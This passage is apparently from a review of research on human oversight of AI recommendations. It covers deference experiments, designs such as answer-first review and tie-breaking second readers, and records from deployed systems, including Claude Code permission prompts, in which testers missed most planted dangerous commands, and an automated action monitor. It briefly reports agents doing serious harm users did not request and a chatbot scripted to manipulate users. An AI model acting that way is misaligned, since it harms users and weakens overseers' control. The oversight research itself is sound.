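Their other attempts to change behaviour, a bonus for the most accurate 10% and making the first three figures all right or all wrong, had no clear effect. The type of error mattered more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without understanding the reporting rules. People with a less favourable view of AI also missed fewer errors, although the researchers measured that attitude rather than assigning it.

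### Who sees the decision

When a reviewer disagrees with an AI, accepting its advice may also hurt the reviewer's reputation. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 people to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. They earned a $5 bonus if their answer for one randomly chosen image was right.

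Everyone joined a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won. Half also knew that the caller would compare their use of the AI with the average. The comparison did not affect their pay.

| | Unobserved | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer right | 80.9% | 78.2% |

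People who expected the comparison followed less of the AI's advice, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Almog calculates that when they kept their own answer instead of the AI's, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Even the unobserved group would have done better if it had followed every recommendation. In the observed group, 42 of 110 people said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of 110 in the unobserved group.

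In an exploratory analysis, the effect came entirely from participants who were not white. The subgroups were small and Almog had no specific explanation, so the finding needs replication before anyone bases policy on it.

The field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, also by Almog, moved the task to a real labour market. Almog hired 450 freelancers whose chances of a better-paid second job depended partly on an evaluator's opinion. When the evaluator could see how often workers switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though the workers knew that evaluators had instructions to judge only expected accuracy. Assuring the evaluator that all the workers had strong records, and letting the workers know, didn't help.

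The workers mainly feared looking unsure of their own judgement, and the fear had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for adopting three extra recommendations than for giving one wrong answer, even though the raters earned more if their partner was accurate.

Radiologists seem to face the opposite pressure. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three sessions they also saw results from a supposed AI, which were deliberately wrong on 12 cases. Before one of these three sessions, the radiologists learned that the AI's results would not stay in the patient's file, and before the other two,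 that they would.

| AI result on the 12 cases | Needless scan when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality | Missed cancer when the AI wrongly reported none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| Deleted from the file | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| Kept in the file | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| Kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The radiologists went along with more of the AI's errors when they expected its verdicts to be kept on file. The difference was significant for needless scans (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its verdict is on file, because a radiologist who wrongly overrode it would have to explain why.

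The evidence for this is thin. The analysis covers only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who saw through the cover story and hadn't noticed the instruction about the file. Those five read eight cases each, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings out of 40. The radiologists also faced no lawsuits. Wrong AI output had a much larger effect, misleading the radiologists whether or not anyone kept it.

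These experiments suggest that the effect of being observed on overriding depends on which decision looks bad in the record. Loan officers have a reason to override a few good recommendations when their manager receives a monthly count of the ones they accept, and to accept a few bad ones when their overrides go to the legal department. A log of whether each decision turned out to be right would create neither pressure, but a bank could keep one only for the loans it grants.

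Reviewers' willingness to override an opinion may also depend on whether it came from a person or an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI. Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision, perhaps because contradicting a colleague is awkward. But the ETH students were less likely to adjust an algorithm's estimate than a nearly identical one from a person, so people aren't always more willing to correct an AI. Even though the second readers in the breast screening study corrected the AI more readily, final accuracy was lower after an AI's opinion (80.8%) than after a person's (85.0%).

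### Feeling responsible and taking the blame

Designers can make overriding unnecessary by removing bad options, but this also changes what the person contributes. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone ran into trouble, such as a broken camera, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or only one.

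After the final video, in which every action led to a crash, people with one option felt less morally responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less. Those with two options felt as responsible as those with six. People with one option made better decisions, but the design guaranteed this because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine videos. Narrowing six options to two did not detectably improve decisions.

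Going from six options to one is close to a change of role. Someone with six options decides what the drone should do, while someone with one can only approve or refuse the AI's choice. People with one option rejected it about 3% of the time, and they had little reason to, since refusing didn't save the drone. Their lower sense of responsibility was therefore fairly accurate. Participants were asked about responsibility only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible go on to override less.

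Other people may not share the reviewer's view of who is responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports a 2026 experiment in which 199 mock jurors divided the fault for two accidents among the victim, the company that deployed an AI, its user and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. When they learned that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim and the user. A reviewer who approved the only suggestion an AI made might therefore feel little responsibility but still be assigned the AI's share of the blame. Expecting this could make reviewers more cautious or more eager to have the AI's verdict on record, but the experiment did not test which.

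### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

Most of these participants were laypeople. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest experiment with professionals. The study recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a summing task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

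A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic counted for or against an applicant.

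The professionals followed both systems equally often. Their oversight didn't prevent the generic AI from producing discriminatory outcomes, and the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before they saw any applicants, the professionals had rated nationality as more important than gender, and in each country they tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. That may be why they let the fair AI correct one bias and not the other. The researchers note that people override a fair system to suit their discriminatory preferences.

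This was in effect a specific disclosure of the system's bias, visible on every screen, but it didn't reduce deference. The incentives are one possible explanation. On the researchers' own data, the generic models predicted who would do well with about 91–92% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones, although the team had no separate test data to confirm this. Someone paid for results had a financial reason to follow the biased system, as a real bank might, and no reward for refusing. The experiment varied the AI but not the reviewer's role, so it can't show whether professionals with a different role would have caught more.

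Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. When their company's interests conflicted with their own views of fairness, the participants put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the system, which neither the warning nor the breakdown of each score had provided.

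## Experiments on designs meant to keep judgement independent

A reviewer who has formed their own view of a case can compare it with the AI's recommendation. Designers have tried to protect that view by asking for it first, adding steps that slow people down before they accept the recommendation, withholding the recommendation, and bringing in a second person. These designs usually take more time, and some also make people reject good advice.

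### Committing to an answer first

In answer-first review, the reviewer records a judgement, then sees the system's and can change their own. The loan officer would enter a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed diseases of the larynx first alone and then with a card showing an AI system's assessment. Across 800 assessments, their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 12.4% of assessments and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.4%. The card helped most when the disease was most serious. Clinicians identified 75.0% of precancerous or malignant lesions with it and 53.9% without it, and raised few extra false alarms. But the AI alone was right for 71.4% of the patients, so the clinicians gained only about a third of what they would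 have gained by accepting every AI assessment.

People tend to keep an answer they already hold. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of decisions made with and without AI advice, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When people were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of −0.63, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and rejected most of both.

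When an answer is a number, people can settle between their own estimate and the AI's. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's, then moved about halfway toward it on average (a weight on advice of 0.51). They moved further under time pressure, when they had the least chance to check the AI's estimate. Answering first therefore does not stop the AI's estimate from influencing the final one. To measure whether answering first reduces that influence, and by how much, researchers would need a comparison group that sees the AI's estimate straight away.

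*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the interface shows any AI output. The paper leaves open whether this first step would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first answer.

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, an organisation can record how often the AI changes their minds. Almog had workers answer first in *Barriers to AI Adoption* partly for this reason, and partly to make clear to them that the researchers could track their switches. Workers followed good advice less often when an evaluator could see how often they switched. A bank that adopts answer-first review might therefore keep the record of switches away from the people who decide on promotions.

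Committing to an answer first improves the final decision only if reviewers can tell which disagreements they are likely to be right about. By the earlier rule, an officer who is right 75% of the time should defer whenever they disagree with an AI that is right 85% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. Recording a first answer then takes a full review and changes no decision. It becomes useful when the officer is much surer of some files than of others, and the accountants' confidence rating could help to identify the files they are surer of.

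### Steps that make people think before accepting

Cognitive forcing means making people do some reasoning before they can accept an output. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Much of the work applying it to AI builds on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

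When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people chose it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% if they went through one of the extra steps. In these cases, 8% of answers were right among people who saw the suggestion immediately, 27% among those who went through an extra step, and 49% among those with no AI. The steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They did not significantly change accuracy across all questions, and people rated the systems that used them as more complex.

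Newer experiments have had mixed results. The clearest success comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), in which students on a data science course each wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. One, for example, cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and others also had to write down why.

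| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Decision with written reason | 41% | 86% | 1.31 | 0.43 |

The last two columns come from applying the earlier formulas to the acceptance rates. Most of the change was in detection, which is unusual among the experiments described so far. The students still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and many of their written reasons were superficial. The instructors had also presented the exercise as preparation for a class discussion, so students may have expected to defend their choices to the class.

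A compulsory written response did not help in *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them at ten points. At one point, it described a hotel warmly but gave a cheaper, better-rated hotel a single plain sentence. A separate AI model monitored the conversation, and an animated dog barked when the model detected manipulation. The warnings therefore came from an outside source, as some disclosures about human advisers do. Some people could dismiss the warning, while others had to type a reply to continue. Two other groups read a briefing beforehand instead.

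| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, and writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss significantly reduced how often they followed the chatbot. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of warning, but there was no sign that the compulsory reply added anything. False alarms may be one reason, since about 30% of the alerts came on messages where the researchers had planned no manipulation, and people in the compulsory-reply group had to stop and reply to those too. The system also accepted any reply, however short.

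Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

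Ghosh and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most. The group that answered them accepted flawed plans significantly less often than the group with the "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than the group with no questions. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging a plan correctly were less than half as high for people who answered the questions about assumptions as for people who answered none (odds ratio 0.45). The two analyses conflict, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that either kind of question works better than asking none. People rated the two kinds together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not make them significantly more accurate.

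Two smaller variations, reflective questions and partial explanations, show some promise. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes an experiment on diabetes decisions in which reflective questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its incorrect ones. Asking people to state their own confidence made little difference. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestions came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations, meant to make people engage more with the suggestions, reduced over-reliance on incorrect ones.

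Unlike the other participants, the students were judging suggestions about their own work. They knew what their proposal was trying to do, and writing a reason may have made them use that knowledge. Explaining each decision would help a loan officer in the same way only if the officer knows something relevant about the file.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An interface can also leave out the recommendation. The loan officer would see the evidence for and against the applicant instead of "approve, 85% confident". Benk and Miller compared the two approaches in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people required less evidence when given recommendations, but their detection ability did not change.

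The 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. They practised on ten sets with feedback and then judged ten without it. One group had no AI. The others had help that the researchers had prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4, and this help was right 70% of the time. The threshold here is the amount of evidence people needed before they declared a theme present, not how suspicious they had to be before they rejected the AI's output.

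| Help from the AI | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. According to Benk and Miller, the people who explored the evidence kept a standard of evidence close to that of people working alone. People with a plain or explained recommendation also lowered their threshold further between practice and test. Participants who knew more about the puzzles were better at detecting themes, but this knowledge did not prevent the shift.

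The largest shift occurred with explanations and uncertainty cues, so adding a confidence figure may not make reviewers more careful. The experiment tested the two together, so either could be responsible.

The case for leaving out the recommendation is weaker than it looks in the table. The evidence-only group did not differ significantly from people without AI, but that doesn't show that it differed from the group given a plain recommendation. The evidence-only and plain-recommendation groups are 0.10 apart, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could easily explain the gap.

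A lower threshold is not always worse. The estimated threshold without AI was 1.16, where 0 means no leaning toward either answer, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. That shift does no harm if missing a theme is as bad as imagining one and themes are present about half the time. But Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst, for whom declaring a match means accusing a suspect. In that job, a tool that lowers the standard of evidence could do serious damage without changing the accuracy figure.

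### Checking answers that are mostly right

Sometimes a reviewer has to check an answer that the AI has already given. AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would let people check systems more capable than themselves. A system that is usually right poses a particular difficulty, because a person who knows its record has good reason to believe each answer before checking it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this situation.

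In the first experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each one, discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and the researchers had chosen questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half the participants first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each option.

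After the conversation, 71% of people's answers were right, compared with about 55% before it and 75% for the model's direct answers. The researchers had expected people working with the model to beat it. Reading both arguments did not significantly raise accuracy overall (73%, against 69% without them), but an analysis the researchers had not planned showed that it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. People who had read both arguments also moved less toward the model's answer. Their average shift was equivalent to going from 50% confidence in that answer to about 74%, compared with 83% without the arguments. Because the model was usually right, this made their stated probabilities less accurate.

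Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. People would find no contradictions if the model were consistently wrong or deceived them competently.

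The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw an answer and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research, or about 16 hours in all. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

| | Right answers |
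|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its list of points, then research | 73% |
| Research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

The list did not help. Among the first 67 people to finish, those who had it did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Experts later judged that only about 40% of the points on the lists were likely to give a non-expert useful guidance. People who were later paid $15 for every right answer did about as well with the list as without it.

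Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong and even when they were paid for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. People may have grown surer each time they confirmed any part of the AI's reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the AI was wrong on questions where the online sources mislead everybody. Comparing the groups on just those questions would help to separate the two explanations.

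The ten people who worked without AI were not part of the randomised comparison, and their average score does not suggest that seeing the AI's answer lowered accuracy. But their scores varied much more than those of people who had seen the AI's answers. Two got 90% and 88% right, better than all 106 of those people, and two others got only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if a shared AI answer pulls good and bad researchers toward the same score.

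An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who talked to a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if their conversation went beyond one turn. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This is a sensible strategy and a form of complementarity, but it helps less as models become able to answer nearly every question their reviewers can.

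### A second reader who has not seen the AI's view

Berger and colleagues propose a design in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. One person and the AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

To test it, they recombined over 41,000 existing judgements by 1,229 people. For each case they took every possible pair of people who had worked without AI, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tie-break design was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The difference comes from what happened when a person and the AI disagreed:

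| Situation | Right in the end: person sees the AI's advice | Right in the end: second reader breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong (21% of cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right (13% of cases) | 80% | 47% |

People stuck to their own answers, which protected them from bad advice but made them miss more good advice. The second reader had no earlier answer to defend, and so sided with a correct AI twice as often. The second reader also sided with the AI more often when it was wrong, because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. Compared with people who saw the AI's advice, the tie-break design was 10 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It would protect an organisation less well if its main concern were rare AI failures.

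This design also takes more labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second reader, depending on the dataset. It was compared with a single person receiving AI advice, so part of the gain may come from the second reader's judgement. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best experts to break ties, since only the disputed cases reach them. Among the weakest third of performers, a strong tiebreaker raised accuracy by 17 points compared with AI advice, while a weak one lowered it by about 1 point.

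In a working bank, the second reader would also have to stay uninformed. An officer who received only disputed files would know they were disputed, and might guess which side the AI had taken. Mixing in some undisputed files would hide which ones were disputed, but would give the officer more to read.

### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

One objection to all these designs is that if the AI is right more often than the person, encouraging the person to think independently will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. The evidence supports this objection for ordinary review. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time. People overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they ended up right in about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

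The tie-break design answers part of the objection, because it uses the person's independent judgement without letting one person overrule a better judge. Berger and colleagues give a formula for its accuracy when all mistakes are independent. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, it simplifies to

accuracy = 2ah + h²(1 − 2a)

| AI | Each person | Tie-break design | Files needing a second reader |
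|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 88% | 33% |
| 85% | 70% | 85% | 36% |
| 85% | 60% | 77% | 43% |

When an AI is 85% accurate, people have to be right a little over 70% of the time for their involvement to raise accuracy. Below that, the objection holds. One of the ten datasets is an extreme case, in which people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI spotted them 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people there would have done at least as well as the tie-break design just by accepting more of the AI's advice.

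Accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose 15% of the AI's approvals are wrong, and the bank lends only when an officer who has not seen the AI's answer also approves. If the officer is right 75% of the time and makes independent mistakes, only 5.6% of the loans that pass both checks will be wrong, but the bank will also turn away a quarter of the good applicants the AI would have approved. The second check saves the bank money only if a bad loan costs more than about 1.9 times as much as a lost good one. An officer who has seen the AI's recommendation and tends to agree with it will stop fewer bad loans.

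The objection also depends on someone knowing how accurate the AI is. Its accuracy may fall when applicants or the economy change, and a bank whose officers accept everything would be slow to find out. If officers decided a random sample of files without the AI, the bank would see any rise in how often they disagreed with it, and this would take far less time than having them answer first on every file.

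### Planted errors as a test of vigilance

When an AI is usually right, a reviewer may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and the approval log will look the same whether or not they are paying attention. Researchers can measure attention by deliberately inserting errors for reviewers to catch. Tao and colleagues placed four flawed suggestions among eight, and Ghosh and colleagues used faulty plans. This method can reveal very little vigilance. In *AI Watchdog*, 80% of participants flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, although they could flag any message at any time.

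A measured catch rate is often much less precise than it looks. Suppose auditors plant 60 errors among the AI's loan recommendations and officers catch about 14% of them. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.088

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. A formula that works better with small numbers gives 7% to 25%. Either way, the officers miss most errors, and the bank needs no larger sample to know that it has a problem. But it couldn't tell whether a training course had helped. If another 60 planted errors after the course produced a catch rate of 25%, the improvement of 11 points would have a margin of error of 14. Narrowing the margin on a single rate of 14% to 3 points would take over 500 planted errors.

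Even these margins assume that each planted error is an independent test. If six officers each receive ten errors and some officers are consistently more careful than others, the 60 results provide less information than 60 independent ones would. A modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same officer widens the range to about 2% to 26%. Planting a single error in each person's work avoids this problem, but it measures only the share of people who catch the error, not how vigilant each person is.

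The catch rate also depends on which errors the auditors plant. The crowdworkers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. A bank that planted only misspelt names could get a high catch rate even if its officers were poor at detecting fraud. The bank should also count how often officers reject sound recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

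Planting errors to test officers can change how they behave. If 1% of the AI's recommendations are wrong and auditors plant enough errors to raise this to 5%, officers who know about it have reason to be more suspicious. By the earlier formula, with equal costs, the evidence they need before overriding falls from 99 to 19. They may then catch more errors during the test than usual. The bank would also need a way to stop payment on any planted loan that an officer approves.

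## Records and tests from deployed systems

In everyday work, an AI's mistakes may be rare, and reviewers have their own tasks to finish. Records from programmers, child-welfare workers, judges and chatbot users show how people defer to AI output or override it under those conditions. But nobody in these cases varied what the system disclosed while keeping everything else the same, so the records can't be used to isolate the effect of a disclosure.

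### Approving a coding agent's actions

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may be right, but an approval rate says little unless we know how many of the requests were bad. Suppose three people each review 1,000 requests:

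| Reviewer | Dangerous requests | Dangerous ones refused | Safe ones refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Spots the only danger but is fussy | 1 | 1 | 29 | 97% |

The gap between prompts and plans is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests. But plans may also need changing more often than single commands do, and users can reject a plan to ask for a better one.

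Anthropic measured vigilance directly with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A separate AI model that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The model did equally well throughout.

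Anthropic was arguing for its own product, since it announces in the article that the automated check will replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may not have known which commands were normal there. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Programmers at work might therefore do better or worse than 13.6%.

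The article doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so the cause of the decline is unclear. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, as ordinary users do, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones (d′) would have fallen from 0.93 early in a session to 0.24 late in it. But if they refused only 0.5% of safe commands late in the session, d′ would not have changed, and testers would just have become readier to approve everything. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect another. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people as they tired.

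The automated check makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them at the time. That version also needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

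Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the test because users chose their own mode, and people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't comparable if the monitoring flags more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

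### What programmers say about the prompts

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

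The survey doesn't directly contradict the 13.6%. Many respondents said their care depends on the request, and 76.6% said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they should catch more dangerous commands than their average attention suggests. But the testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands, so people may overestimate how well they switch from skimming to reading. The survey respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and they reported their own habits without being observed.

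Reading prompts carefully may not be enough, because they often don't show what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that the review step played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Pilots whose flight automation gave them poor feedback were in a similar position. The reports can't show how often such problems occur, because users don't report sessions that went well.

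Many users stop approving individual actions. As of mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. By contrast, people in Yan's simulated day who could set rules in advance mostly chose to be asked. But they faced at most 18 prompts, while Anthropic describes users facing dozens or hundreds a day. People may want to be asked until they see how frequent the prompts are. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that approving each step "defeats the point of being faster".

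An Anthropic study from February 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In effect, they had moved from approving actions to something like vetoing them. The extra interruptions could mean that they were watching closely, or only that the agent did more things worth interrupting when nobody had approved them first. The study doesn't show whether approving or vetoing catches more errors.

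On the hardest tasks, the agent stopped to ask the user a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Stopping to ask is a kind of uncertainty disclosure that, unlike a hedge, requires a response. Researchers could usefully test whether users gave better answers to these questions than to routine permission prompts.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The programmers' records contain few known errors. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some in a setting where mistakes could do serious harm. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each case for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will call again. When the predicted risk of removal was high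 enough, the tool labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

The county later found that the tool had miscalculated some inputs, often recording a zero where the family had a history, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

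| Cases | Screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, other cases | around 30% |

Workers went along with mistaken "mandatory" labels less often than with the labels in general, even though refusing any of these labels required a supervisor's approval. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correct and mistaken labels must be somewhat larger than 9 points. Workers were better still at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated those with understated scores about twice as often as the others. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

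The workers did not simply ignore the tool. After it arrived, they screened in 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while their overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could correct the scores because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records in a separate system that still held the right information, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who joined later might not have the same skill. The tool gave only a score. An explanation might have exposed the missing history, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the records.

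This record is more encouraging than most of the experiments, but it has limits. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the fault did not affect cases at random. The recalculated score is also only a better prediction, so a decision that agrees with it can still be wrong. More than half of the mistakenly labelled cases still led to an investigation. Nobody tested the tool without the approval rule, so requiring a supervisor's consent may have discouraged some good overrides, as extra work did among the crowdworkers who checked greenhouse gas figures.

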